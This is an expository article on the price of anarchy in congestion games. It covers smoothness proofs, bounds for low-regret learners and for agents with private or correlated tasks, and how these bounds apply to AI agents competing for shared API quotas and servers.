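# The price of anarchy under limited information, and how far its bounds apply to AI agents

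## What does the price of anarchy measure?

The price of anarchy is the ratio between a group's total cost when each agent chooses for itself and the lowest total cost a planner could achieve by choosing for all of them. The ratio is 1 when self-interested choice adds nothing to that lowest cost, and 2 when it doubles it. Researchers first worked out such ratios for traffic on networks, where drivers or data packets crowd onto the same links, and later for auctions and the siting of facilities. Many AI agents now share servers, request quotas and calendars with nobody directing them all, which raises the question of whether the same ratios can bound their losses.

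A game specifies the agents, the choices open to each, and each agent's cost given everyone's choices. Many of the best-known ratios concern congestion games, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. In a congestion game, each agent picks one or more resources, such as roads or servers, from the options open to it. A resource's cost to each user depends only on its load, the number of agents using it, and an agent's cost is the sum over the resources it picks. The social cost is the sum of all the agents' costs, so a resource with load x that costs each user c(x) contributes x · c(x). Much of the theory assumes affine costs, c(x) = ax + b with a and b not negative, where b is a fixed delay and a is the extra delay that each user adds.

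A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Every congestion game has at least one in which nobody randomises. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues retell Rosenthal's proof of this in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. The proof uses the sum of c(1) + c(2) + … + c(x) over all resources. When one agent switches, this sum changes by exactly as much as that agent's own cost. So if agents keep switching, one at a time, whenever they gain, the sum falls at every step. There are finitely many combinations of choices, so the switching has to stop, and it can only stop at an equilibrium.

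A game may have several equilibria, some much worse than others. The price of anarchy takes the one with the highest social cost and divides it by the lowest social cost of any combination of choices, whether or not that combination is an equilibrium. As Roughgarden (2015) notes in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, an upper bound on this ratio holds for every equilibrium, so an analyst need not predict which one the agents will reach. (Where agents collect benefits instead of paying costs, the ratio is the worst equilibrium welfare over the best welfare, and it lies between 0 and 1.)

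### Two servers and 100 jobs

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. The textbook chapter *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) presents it with two roads and a continuous stream of traffic, but it works just as well with 100 agents that each send one job to one of two servers. Server A always takes 1 second, while Server B takes x/100 seconds when it has x jobs.

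| Jobs on B | Seconds per job on B | Total seconds, both servers | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 100 | yes |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99.01 | yes |
| 75 | 0.75 | 81.25 | no |
| 50 | 0.50 | 75 | no |

B is never slower than A, so an agent that considers only its own job has no reason to leave B. At the worst equilibrium, all 100 jobs are on B and the total time is 100 seconds. A planner would minimise the total, x · x/100 + (100 − x), where x is the number of jobs on B. The minimum is 75 seconds, at x = 50. The price of anarchy is therefore 100/75, or 4/3.

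The gap arises because each agent delays the others without bearing that delay itself. When B already has 50 jobs, an agent at A can cut its wait from 1 second to 0.51 seconds by moving there, so it moves. But it also adds 0.01 seconds to each of the 50 jobs already at B, or 0.50 seconds in all. The move therefore cuts the total wait at A by 1 second and raises it at B by 1.01 seconds. Beyond an even split, every further move raises the total wait but shortens the moving agent's own, until B is no faster than A. At the worst equilibrium, every agent waits 1 second. At the even split, 50 agents still wait 1 second and the other 50 wait half as long, so no agent is worse off.

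Each agent knows how both servers behave and can work out where the others will go, so the whole 25-second loss comes from their choosing without coordination, not from a lack of information.

### How bad it can get

The price of anarchy has two standard values for affine costs. For large-population games, where each agent is a negligible part of the traffic, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the ratio never exceeds 4/3. This bound holds for any network, and Pigou's two-road example reaches it. For finite games, where each agent's own load matters, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias showed in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games* that the maximum is 5/2.

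Three agents are enough for the price of anarchy to reach 5/2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias use six resources, h1 to h3 and g1 to g3, and the cost of a resource to each of its users equals its number of users. Agent 1 can choose either the pair h1 and g1 or the triple g2, h2 and h3. The other two agents have the same options with the indices shifted cyclically by one for each agent. If all three choose their pairs, each resource has one user and each agent has a cost of 2. If all three choose their triples, every h has two users and every g has one, so each agent has a cost of 5. No agent can then lower its cost by switching to its pair alone, because it would share its h with two others and its g with one, for a cost of 3 + 2 = 5.

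"Worst case" thus refers to both the worst equilibrium of a game and the worst game in its class. The 100-job example is a finite game, so the general guarantee for it is only 5/2, although its actual ratio is 4/3. Such a bound limits how high the ratio can be but does not predict the ratio in a particular game. Equilibria that reach the bound may be fragile. In the three-agent game, for example, each agent does exactly as well by switching to its good option as by staying put. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2026) cites an earlier result that whenever a resource-allocation game with payoff-maximising agents attains the worst-case bound, the agents are indifferent between their equilibrium choice and their choice in an optimal outcome. The guarantee improves as their preference for the equilibrium choice gets stronger.

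These results depend heavily on the affine form. Suppose server B takes (x/100) to the tenth power seconds, which makes it fast until it is nearly full and then sharply slower. All 100 jobs on B is still an equilibrium with a total of 100 seconds, but a planner who diverts 21 jobs to A brings the total down to about 28.5, so the ratio is 3.5. With higher powers the ratio climbs towards 100, the number of jobs, and in a large-population game it grows without limit. Roughgarden and Tardos also proved a different kind of guarantee that holds for arbitrary increasing delays. In a large population, the total delay of selfish traffic is no more than that of twice as much traffic routed optimally.

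Anshelevich and colleagues called the ratio for the best equilibrium, instead of the worst, the "price of stability". It measures what a designer can achieve by proposing an outcome that no agent will want to leave. For the two servers, it is 99.01/75, or about 1.32. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) proved in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* that it is at most 1.6 for finite affine games in general, compared with 5/2 for the price of anarchy.

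### Where the idea came from

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, asked how much performance the internet loses because its users act selfishly and no authority regulates them. In their model, several agents each send traffic over one of m identical parallel links, and each agent's delay equals the total traffic on its link. They defined the social cost as the expected load on the busiest link, not the sum of delays. With two links and two agents sending one unit of traffic each, it is an equilibrium for each agent to choose a link by flipping a coin. Half the time they choose the same link and it carries 2 units; otherwise each link carries 1. The expected load on the busiest link is therefore 3/2, while the optimum is 1. The paper proves that the ratio for two identical links never exceeds 3/2, however many agents there are.

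The price of anarchy depends on the choice of social cost. In the journal version, *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009), the expected delay of any single agent stays below twice the optimum for any number of links, but the ratio for the busiest link grows slowly but without limit as links are added. A system can perform tolerably on average while one server is badly overloaded. The ratios for AI agents in the rest of the discussion use the sum of costs unless stated otherwise.

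The 1999 paper called its measure the "coordination ratio"; Papadimitriou coined "price of anarchy" in 2001. The idea of a ratio came from computer science, which already used two similar ones. An approximation ratio compares a fast algorithm's answer with the best answer, on problems too hard to solve exactly in reasonable time, so it measures how much worse the result is because computing is limited. A competitive ratio compares an algorithm that must act before it sees later requests with one that knows them all in advance, so it measures the loss from not knowing the future. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted to isolate the loss from lack of coordination, so they assumed that agents know the situation facing all the others and can compute whatever they need. An AI agent on a shared server probably has limited computing power, can't see future requests and doesn't coordinate with other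 agents, which makes the theory harder to apply.

### AI agents as players

The model's terms are easy to apply to AI agents. A resource is anything that several agents share, load is their total demand on it, and cost is waiting time, failed calls or money. AI providers meter access to their models in requests and in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on AI systems in use, Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each organisation, and OpenAI refuses a request as soon as an organisation hits any one of six limits. A company's agents therefore compete for one quota even if they never exchange a message. On a compute cluster, the resource is processor time. For assistants that book meetings, it is a room at a given hour, which can hold only one meeting. An agent that pursues its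 own task and gives no weight to others' delays behaves just like the selfish driver, even if it isn't greedy.

In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (*HiveMind*, 2026) started 11 coding agents at once on a single API key, the credential a program uses to call a provider's model. Three of the agents failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each, although the service could have served all 11 in turn. According to the researchers, starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the failures.

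The price of anarchy describes an equilibrium, and nothing suggests that these agents were at one, so it would be a mistake to call 8 completed tasks out of 11 a price of anarchy. An agent that failed would probably have done better to wait a few seconds, had it known. The costs are also not affine. In simulations by Agyemang and colleagues with a limit of 50 requests a minute, five uncoordinated agents all finished their work, but when there were ten, all of them failed. Under a hard quota, the cost is almost zero up to the limit and very high beyond it, which is closer to the tenth-power server than to Pigou's road.

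### What the agents cannot see

The agents in the two-server example know everything relevant. Real ones have a partial view, and the gaps are of four kinds.

- Unknown tasks of others. An agent knows its own job but not how many other jobs there are, how large they are or where they have to go.
- Unknown resource state. The agent does not know how fast or how large the resource currently is. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents decide at each step whether to try for a shared resource without knowing that it has a capacity limit. They do not know how many rivals they have either, so this gap and the previous one can occur together.
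- Out-of-date reports. The agent sees a report on the resource, but the report lags behind the truth. If a report shows that server B was empty a minute ago, everyone who reads it may go there.
- Feedback only on one's own choice. The agent learns how long its job took on B and never finds out how long it would have taken on A.

Missing information causes a separate loss, which is easy to confuse with the price of anarchy. In a variant of the example, server A takes either 0 or 2 seconds, with equal probability, and the agents cannot see which. A still takes 1 second on average, so the agents all still choose B and take 100 seconds in total. A planner who could see A's state would send every job to A when it takes 0 seconds and every job to B when A takes 2, for an average total of 50 seconds, the full-information optimum. A planner who knew only what the agents know could do no better than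 the even split, which averages 75 seconds, the same-information optimum. The agents' total is therefore twice the full-information optimum. That ratio of 2 is the product of 3/2 from missing information, which coordination could not remove, and 4/3 from uncoordinated choice.

### What the bounds assume

Some of the assumptions behind the bounds troubled their authors from the start. Roughgarden and Tardos called it unrealistic that agents can evaluate delays with perfect precision and that each is a negligible part of the traffic, and they tested how far their results depend on both. Roughgarden later stressed that a bound on equilibria means little if the agents never reach one. For AI agents the list of doubts is longer:

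- Must the agents be at a Nash equilibrium, or is it enough that they learn with little regret, that is, do about as well over time as the best single fixed choice would have done?
- Does the bound survive when agents do not know each other's tasks?
- Does it survive when they cannot see the state of the resource, and against which optimum?
- What if agents misjudge their costs, or care about more than their own?
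- What if a round does not start afresh, because unfinished work carries over from the one before?
- Does learning settle down to the kind of play that the bound covers?
- Do agents built on language models choose well enough, given what they see?
- Do agents still choose independently when they are copies of one model?
- How much of the loss depends on the rule that shares out the resource, which a designer could change?

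## How is a bound proved, and why does it cover learners?

The bounds of 5/2 and 4/3 assume an equilibrium, which AI agents that share a server may never reach. But the usual proof of such a bound uses very little of that assumption. In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden identified this method of proof, named it a smoothness argument, and showed that every bound it yields also holds for agents that play repeatedly with little regret.

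### The smoothness argument

Take any combination of choices s, good or bad, and a combination o with the lowest possible social cost. Write C(s) and C(o) for their social costs. Now suppose that one agent alone switches from its choice in s to the choice that o assigns to it, and note what it would then pay. Do the same for every other agent, each time starting again from s. D(s) stands for the sum of these hypothetical costs. (It is not the social cost of any real outcome, because the agents never switch together.)

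A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, for two numbers λ > 0 and μ < 1, if every s satisfies

D(s) ≤ λ · C(o) + μ · C(s).

When both numbers are small, an agent that moves to its part of the optimum is not hurt much if the others do not move to theirs. If s is a Nash equilibrium of such a game, proving the bound takes three steps.

1. C(s) ≤ D(s). At an equilibrium no agent gains by switching alone, so each pays at most what it would pay after switching to its part of o. Adding this up over the agents gives the inequality.
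2. D(s) ≤ λ · C(o) + μ · C(s), because the game is smooth.
3. Hence C(s) ≤ λ · C(o) + μ · C(s). Subtracting μ · C(s) and dividing by 1 − μ gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(o).

Only step 1 assumes that the agents choose rationally, and the assumption is weak. Each agent must do at least as well as it would by playing its part of the optimum, but it need not have found its best choice. Step 2 depends only on the cost functions, so it holds however foolishly the agents behave.

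### Why affine costs give 5/2 and 4/3

To apply this to a finite congestion game with affine costs, take one resource with cost ax + b. Suppose y agents use it in o and z agents use it in s. An agent that switches to it finds at most z others there, so it pays at most a(z + 1) + b. Since y agents have this resource in their part of the optimum, it contributes at most y · (a(z + 1) + b) to D(s). The proof then rests on an inequality that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found, which holds for all whole numbers y and z from zero up:

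y(z + 1) ≤ 5/3 · y² + 1/3 · z².

To check the inequality, we subtract the left side from the right and multiply by 12, which gives 20y² + 4z² − 12yz − 12y. This equals (2z − 3y)² + y(11y − 12). If y is 0 or at least 2, neither term is negative. If y is 1, the expression is (2z − 3)² − 1, which is not negative because 2z − 3 is odd and so its square is at least 1.

Multiplying the inequality by a and adding the fixed delays gives

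y · (a(z + 1) + b) ≤ 5/3 · (ay + b)y + 1/3 · (az + b)z.

Adding the fixed part preserves the inequality, because b·y ≤ 5/3 · b·y. The right side contains the resource's contributions to C(o) and C(s). Summing over all resources shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the bound is (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

The two sides of the inequality are equal when y is 1 and z is 1 or 2, which are the loads in the three-agent game that reaches 5/2. The inequality can fail if y and z aren't restricted to whole numbers. With y = 1 and z = 1.5, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is about 2.42.

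In a large population, one more agent makes no difference to the load, so the "+1" disappears and the resource contributes (az + b)y to D(s). The square (y − z/2)² is never negative, which means that yz ≤ y² + z²/4, and therefore

(az + b)y ≤ (ay + b)y + 1/4 · (az + b)z.

The game is (1, 1/4)-smooth, so the bound is 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. Here the tight case is z = 2y, where the equilibrium load is twice the optimal load, as on the faster server in the 100-job example.

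That example is a finite game, but the calculation can use the fact that each job is small. Each job slows server B by 0.01 seconds, and 50 agents use it at the optimum, so the "+1" adds at most 0.5 seconds to D(s). The total time at any equilibrium is therefore at most 4/3 · (75 + 0.5), or about 100.7 seconds, and the actual worst case is 100 seconds. A system with many small jobs is much closer to the large-population bound than to 5/2.

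### From equilibria to learners

Agents may also randomise, and their random choices may be linked. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives the example of a traffic light that lets one of two drivers go and stops the other. The drivers could not produce this pattern by flipping separate coins. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of the agents' choices, linked or independent, in which no agent would lower its average cost by committing in advance to one fixed choice. Coarse correlated equilibria include every Nash equilibrium and many other distributions.

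The three steps work for all of them. An agent's part of the optimum is a fixed choice that doesn't depend on what the others do, so it is one of the commitments that would not help. Step 1 therefore holds on average. Step 2 holds for every s, so it also holds on average, and the same bound λ/(1 − μ) follows for the average social cost.

When agents play many rounds, the record of past rounds serves as the joint distribution. If no agent has any regret, meaning that none would have done better by making the same fixed choice in every round, the record is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, had already proposed defining selfish behaviour by low regret instead of equilibrium. They called the worst ratio between the average cost of such play and the optimal cost the "price of total anarchy", and proved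 that for finite affine congestion games it is 5/2, the same as the price of anarchy. Roughgarden's extension theorem explains why the two are equal, by showing that the proof of the bound requires only low regret.

Play without regret can look very different from an equilibrium. In an example from Roughgarden, four agents each send a job to one of six servers, and a server with x jobs takes x seconds for each of them. In every round, the jobs all go either to servers 1, 3 and 5 or to servers 2, 4 and 6, with two jobs on one server and one on each of the other two. If all such arrangements occur equally often, each agent shares a server half the time and waits 1.5 seconds on average. If an agent had used the same server in every round, it would have shared that server with an average of 0.5 other jobs and also waited 1.5 seconds on average. So no agent has any regret, even though three servers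 are empty in every round.

The total here is 6 seconds a round, while the optimum is 4, with the four jobs on four different servers. Without randomisation, every equilibrium of this game is optimal. Learners can therefore do worse than the equilibria of their particular game, but the bound for the whole class of games still covers them.

Some bounds hold for equilibria but do not carry over to learners. When every agent picks exactly one server from the same list and costs are affine, equilibria without randomisation never cost more than 4/3 of the optimum, even in finite games. The six-server pattern belongs to this class and has a ratio of 3/2, so the 4/3 bound cannot hold for learners. According to Roughgarden, the known proofs of that bound rely on facts about equilibrium beyond the comparison in step 1. Before applying a published bound to learning agents, an operator has to check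 how it was proved.

The distinction matters less in large populations, because all coarse correlated equilibria of a congestion game then have the same cost. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) showed that low-regret play in large-population routing also comes close to equilibrium.

Low regret is not hard to achieve in principle. In one standard method, which Roughgarden describes in the lectures, an agent tracks how well each option would have done so far and picks options at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with that record. The number of rounds it needs grows in proportion to (log m)/ε², where m is the number of options and ε is the regret it tolerates per round, relative to the range of possible payoffs. Going from two servers to 1,000 multiplies the number of rounds by about ten, and halving the tolerated regret multiplies it by four. The method requires the agent to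 know how well the options it did not choose would have done. An agent that sees only the result of its own choice can still reduce its regret, as the textbook chapter *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* explains, but it has to try the other options occasionally.

### Keeping regret in the bound

Real learners always have some regret, and it is better to keep it in the calculation than to assume it away. For each agent, take the amount per round by which its average cost exceeds the average cost of its best fixed choice. Let R be the sum of these amounts over all agents, and A the average social cost per round. Step 1 then says that A is at most the average of D(s) plus R, and the rest of the argument gives

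A ≤ (λ · C(o) + R)/(1 − μ).

For the two affine cases this becomes:

| Affine congestion games | λ | μ | Average social cost is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 5/3 | 1/3 | 5/2 · C(o) + 3/2 · R |
| Large-population | 1 | 1/4 | 4/3 · C(o) + 4/3 · R |

R is a total, in the same units as the costs. If each of 100 agents could have saved 0.02 seconds a round, R is 2 seconds, which adds 3 seconds to the finite bound. Only the total counts, so an agent that beats its best fixed choice offsets one that falls short. Roughgarden cites a result that the condition cannot be weakened further: some play with no regret on average over the agents is as bad as the best smoothness bound allows.

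Regret can also be measured as a percentage. If each agent's average cost is at most 1 + ε times that of its best fixed choice, the bound for finite affine games is 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) times the optimum. That is about 2.9 times the optimum when ε is 10% and 5 times when ε is 50%. At 200% this formula gives no bound, though other values of λ and μ still do.

The bound does not require the agents to choose independently. Suppose the four agents in the six-server game all go to server 1 in every round. Each waits 4 seconds, for a total of 16, which is four times the optimum and well above the ratio of 5/2. But each could have waited 1 second at an empty server, so each has a regret of 3 and R is 12. The bound is then 10 + 18 = 28 seconds, which is above the actual total. If the agents move together from server to server, each would have waited 1.5 seconds on average by staying at one server, so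 R is still 10. In the pattern with three busy servers, the agents' choices are just as tightly correlated, yet R is zero and the total is only 6. The bound therefore weakens with regret, however correlated the choices are. It also follows that whenever agents with affine costs have a total cost above 5/2 times the optimum, some of them are repeatedly passing up a better fixed choice.

The guarantee covers the sum of the agents' costs, not the load on the busiest link. Blum and colleagues give an example in which the sum is near its optimum but the busiest link's load is far above its own. There are 100 agents and 100 identical links. Groups of five take turns sharing link 1, while the other 95 agents each have a link to themselves. An agent's average delay is 1.2, and moving permanently to any other link would have raised it to about 1.95, so no agent has regret. The sum of delays is 20%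 above the optimum. But link 1 always carries five units of traffic, while no link carries more than one at the optimum. With n links, the ratio between these two loads grows in proportion to the square root of n. At equilibrium, the corresponding ratio grows far more slowly.

### When agents collect benefits

The argument also works when agents receive payoffs instead of incurring costs. Write W(s) for the welfare of an outcome s, and P(s) for the total payoff the agents would get if each switched alone from s to its part of the optimal outcome o. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if P(s) ≥ λ · W(o) − μ · W(s) for every outcome s. At an equilibrium s, the agents' payoffs add up to at least P(s), so if welfare is at least the sum of the payoffs, then W(s) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) · W(o).

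Adrian Vetta used this kind of reasoning in 2002 for a broad class that he called valid utility games. Welfare in these games has diminishing returns, so that an addition is worth less the more is already there. The bound of 1/2 also requires that additions never reduce welfare. Two further conditions concern the payoffs:

- Each agent's payoff is at least its marginal contribution, the amount by which welfare would fall if it withdrew.
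- The payoffs together do not exceed welfare.

A server that admits jobs by lottery meets these conditions. Suppose it has room for K jobs, each admitted job is worth v, and x jobs apply. If x is at most K, the server admits them all; otherwise it draws K of them at random. It produces welfare equal to v times the smaller of x and K. One more job adds v while there is room and nothing afterwards, so returns diminish and welfare never falls. The first condition holds because a job on a server with room receives v and contributes v, while a job on an oversubscribed server has an expected payoff of v · K/x and contributes nothing, since another job would take its place. The second condition holds with equality because the expected payoffs on a server add up to the value of the jobs it admits.

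These conditions make the game (1, 1)-smooth. Start from s and add the agents' optimal choices one at a time. By the first condition, an agent that switches to its optimal choice receives at least what that choice adds to the others' choices in s. By diminishing returns, this is at least what the same choice adds to s and the optimal choices already added. These additions sum to the welfare of s and o combined, minus W(s), which is at least W(o) − W(s). The agents' payoffs from switching therefore sum to at least W(o) − W(s), so equilibrium welfare is at least half the optimum. With regret, average welfare is at least (W(o) − R)/2. Blum and colleagues proved a bound of this kind directly.

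An example with ten agents and ten servers, where each server has one place, comes close to the worst case. Server 1's place is worth 10 and every other place is worth 1. One agent can use only server 1, and each of the others can use server 1 or a server of its own. If all ten apply to server 1, each expects 10/10 = 1, no less than it could get elsewhere. Welfare is 10, and the optimum is 19. In Roughgarden's general version, the ratio of welfare to the optimum approaches 1/2 as the number of agents grows, and *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives a two-agent game that reaches 1/2 exactly.

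The conditions can fail in ordinary settings. If one job is worth 10 and three others are worth 0.1 each, and all four enter a lottery for a single place on a server, expected welfare is about 2.6, roughly a quarter of what the server would produce if the small jobs stayed out. Each small job lowers welfare by joining, which the conditions rule out. Where the conditions hold, the bound applies without further analysis of the game. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) checked them for a model of competing generative AI tools and obtained the same factor of 2, which some instances of the model approach.

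Vetta's bound is unusually robust to misbehaviour. Blum and colleagues showed that even with any number of added agents acting arbitrarily, total welfare is still at least half of what the low-regret agents could have achieved on their own. The bound is less robust to missing information. According to *The power of mediators* (2025), the guarantee of 1/2 still holds when agents' private information is independent across agents, but if that information is correlated, the guarantee for n agents falls to the order of 1/√n.

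### Whether a better proof could help

No proof can improve on 5/2 for finite affine games, because the three-agent game reaches it. Roughgarden proved that smoothness also gives the best possible bounds for congestion games more generally. His result covers the class of all congestion games whose cost functions come from a given set, provided the functions in that set are never negative and never decrease as load rises. The best bound that smoothness can give for such a class equals the worst ratio among its equilibria without randomisation. The worst-case bound over the whole class is therefore the same for agents with low regret as for agents at equilibrium.

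Values of λ and μ such as 5/3 and 1/3 come from a condition in the proof. For a cost function c, they must satisfy c(z + 1) · y ≤ λ · c(y) · y + μ · c(z) · z for every pair of loads y and z. When c(x) = x, the pair y = 1, z = 1 requires λ + μ ≥ 2, and the pair y = 1, z = 2 requires λ + 4μ ≥ 3. The ratio λ/(1 − μ) is smallest where both hold with equality, at λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The same two pairs of loads can be used to build a game that reaches the bound, and Roughgarden's construction uses the same method for other cost functions. For polynomial costs, the worst ratio grows exponentially with the degree but does not depend on the number of agents.

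If the set of cost functions includes one that is zero up to some load and positive beyond it, the worst ratio is infinite. Suppose each resource in the three-agent game is free for a single user and costs every user 1 when there are two or more. If all three agents choose their triples, each has a cost of 2, from the two resources it shares. An agent that switched to its pair would also have a cost of 2, so this is an equilibrium, while the optimum has a cost of zero. A request quota that is free up to its limit has this kind of cost function, so no finite multiple of the optimal cost bounds the equilibrium cost for such quotas in general. Counting completed jobs as benefits, as in the lottery, instead of counting failures as costs does give a usable bound.

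## Does the bound hold when agents do not know each other's tasks?

The bounds so far apply to a fixed game, in which each agent's task stays the same from round to round. An AI agent that sends a job to a shared server usually doesn't know what other agents need from the server at that moment. For affine congestion games, the bound of 5/2 still holds without this knowledge if the agents' tasks are statistically independent. If the tasks are correlated, the loss relative to a planner who sees every task can be arbitrarily large, and only a weaker guarantee holds.

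### Types, priors and equilibrium

Game theorists call an agent's private information about its task its type. The agents' types come from a probability distribution called the prior. Every agent knows the prior but sees only its own type. A strategy specifies a choice for each type the agent might have. At a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, no agent can lower its expected cost by changing its choice for any of its types, given the prior and the others' strategies.

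Suppose two agents share servers A and B, and each job takes x seconds on a server with x jobs. Each agent has one job, which is equally likely to be tied to A, perhaps because its data are there, or flexible, meaning it can run on either server. The two jobs are independent. If both agents send flexible jobs to B, each agent's job is equally likely to find the other on A or on B. A flexible job then takes 1.5 seconds on average on either server, so neither agent gains by switching, and this is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The jobs land on the same server half the time and take 4 seconds in total. Otherwise they take 2, so the average total is 3 seconds.

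A planner who saw both tasks would separate the jobs unless both were tied to A, and would average 2.5 seconds, so the ratio is 1.2. All the loss comes from missing information, because no plan in which each agent knows only its own task averages less than 3 seconds.

### The extension theorem

*The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) and, independently, *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (Syrgkanis, 2018) proved that the same smoothness bounds hold at Bayes-Nash equilibria if the agents' types are independent. In Roughgarden's version for costs, the expected social cost at every Bayes-Nash equilibrium is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the expected full-information optimum.

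In the original smoothness proof, each agent switches to its part of the optimum. An agent cannot do this when tasks are private, because its part usually depends on what the others need. In the new proof, the agent instead guesses the others' tasks and switches to its part of the optimum for that guess.

1. An agent draws imaginary tasks for all the others from the prior, works out the optimum for its own real task and those imaginary ones, and plays its part. It could do this with the information it has, so at equilibrium it would not gain by it. The expected equilibrium cost is therefore at most the sum of the agents' expected costs from switching in this way, one at a time.
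2. The others' real tasks and the imaginary ones are independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected cost of a switch stays the same if the two trade places. The agent now plays its part of the optimum for the real tasks, while the others make the choices that their equilibrium strategies prescribe for the imaginary tasks. A single imaginary draw can serve all the agents, because sharing it does not change the expected value of a sum.
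3. Every agent is now switching to its part of one optimum, o, against one combination of choices, s. By smoothness, the sum is at most λ · C(o) + μ · C(s). On average, C(o) is the full-information optimum. C(s) averages to the equilibrium cost, because the imaginary tasks have the same distribution as the real ones. Rearranging gives the bound, as before.

In the two-server example, suppose the planner sends agent 1 to A and agent 2 to B when both jobs are flexible. If agent 1 has a flexible job, it draws an imaginary job for agent 2. It then goes to B if the imaginary job is tied, or to A if the imaginary job is flexible.

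Step 3 needs a stronger form of smoothness than before, because o and s belong to different sets of tasks. Congestion games have this property because the inequality behind their bound depends only on how many users a resource has in each outcome. The inequality therefore holds whatever tasks those users have, and the bound is still 5/2.

Syrgkanis requires only ordinary smoothness for each combination of tasks, but assumes that an agent has the same options whatever its task. The proof must handle agents that make choices meant for other tasks, so it uses the equilibrium condition a second time. No agent gains by acting as if it had a different task, so the mismatched choices produce no more welfare than the equilibrium does. This argument works for payoffs. Syrgkanis also states the results for costs, but there the mismatch raises the total cost, and the proof would need an upper limit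 on that total. For costs, it seems safer to check Roughgarden's stronger condition.

The full-information optimum is a demanding benchmark. The planner sees every task and each agent sees one, so the factor of 5/2 covers the loss from missing information and the loss from uncoordinated choice together. A particular game can still get worse when tasks become private, but the worst case over all affine games does not. (Uncertainty about the resource itself, such as a server of unknown speed, is a separate matter.)

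### Unknown destinations, sizes and participation

Roughgarden applied the theorem to two routing games with affine costs. In the first, each agent sends one unit of traffic through a known network, and its type is its origin and destination. The bound is 5/2. For an AI agent, the equivalent type would be the set of servers or tools that can handle its job. In the second, the origins and destinations are public but the amount of traffic is private, and an agent's cost is its delay multiplied by its traffic. The bound is (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618, the same as when the amounts are known. This bound also holds when the origins, destinations and amounts are all private, even if larger amounts tend to go to particular destinations, as long as different agents' tasks are independent.

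In a simpler case, an agent's type is only whether it has a job at all. *Ordinary and Prophet Planning under Uncertainty in Bernoulli Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which each agent takes part independently with a known probability. For affine costs, it gives the exact worst-case ratios against two planners, one who sees which agents take part before assigning routes and one who must assign routes beforehand. The ratios depend on the highest participation probability of any agent.

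| Highest participation probability | Against the same-information optimum | Against the full-information optimum |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 4/3 | about 2.13 |
| 1/2 | 5/3 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 5/2 |

If each agent is active at most a quarter of the time, the guarantee is much better than 5/2 when the system is compared with a planner who knows no more than the agents. The guarantee improves much less against a planner who sees which agents are present, because that planner can spread them out. The worst games for the two benchmarks can differ, so dividing one column by the other does not give the loss from missing information in any particular game.

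Agents may not reach a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, notes that computing even an approximate one is hard in general for two players with a fixed number of actions. As when tasks are known, the bound can assume low-regret learning instead of equilibrium. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) extends the guarantee for low-regret play to games in which players' values are drawn afresh each round, and Fujii extends most of the existing smoothness bounds to another kind of low-regret learning. Fujii's bounds also assume independent types.

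### When tasks are correlated

Roughgarden gives a counterexample with correlated types. In the version with 100 agents, there are 110 servers, and each job on a server with x jobs takes x seconds. All agents share ten randomly chosen servers, and each agent also has one of the other 100, randomly assigned, to itself. Each agent learns which 11 servers it can use, but not which one is its own.

A planner who sees all the tasks sends every agent to its own server, and the total is 100 seconds. The agents cannot tell their 11 servers apart, so each picking one at random is an equilibrium. About 91 agents then land on the ten common servers, and the expected total is about 918 seconds. The ratio is 9.2, although the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth even in the stronger sense. With n agents the ratio grows roughly as √n, so no constant bound is possible.

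The proof fails at step 2. An agent's own task now gives information about the others' tasks, so each agent has to draw its imaginary tasks from a different distribution. The draws no longer form a single combination of choices s, so we cannot apply the smoothness inequality to the sum.

Nearly all of the loss in this example comes from missing information. Whatever rule an agent follows, it has only a 1 in 11 chance of picking its own server. Any plan based on the agents' own information therefore sends an average of about 91 agents to the common servers. Even if they are spread evenly, the expected total is at least 835 seconds. Uncoordinated choice adds at most 10% to this total.

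The bound still holds when types are correlated if each agent's part of the optimum depends only on its own type. The agent then knows its part and need not draw imaginary tasks, so the original three steps work. Roughgarden's example is the auctions in which search engines sell advertising slots. If every bidder bids half of what a click is worth to it, the bids rank the bidders correctly whatever the others' values are. Even with correlated values, this guarantees a quarter of the optimal welfare, which later work raised to 0.342. In routing, by contrast, the best path for one agent usually depends on where the others are going.

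The same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee for all affine congestion games. Each agent's part in the same-information optimum depends, by definition, only on its own type. The smoothness inequality for these games holds for any plan, not just the full-information optimum, so the equilibrium cost is at most 5/2 times the cost of the same-information optimum, however strongly the tasks are correlated. Correlation can greatly increase the loss from missing information, but it does not increase the worst-case loss from uncoordinated choice.

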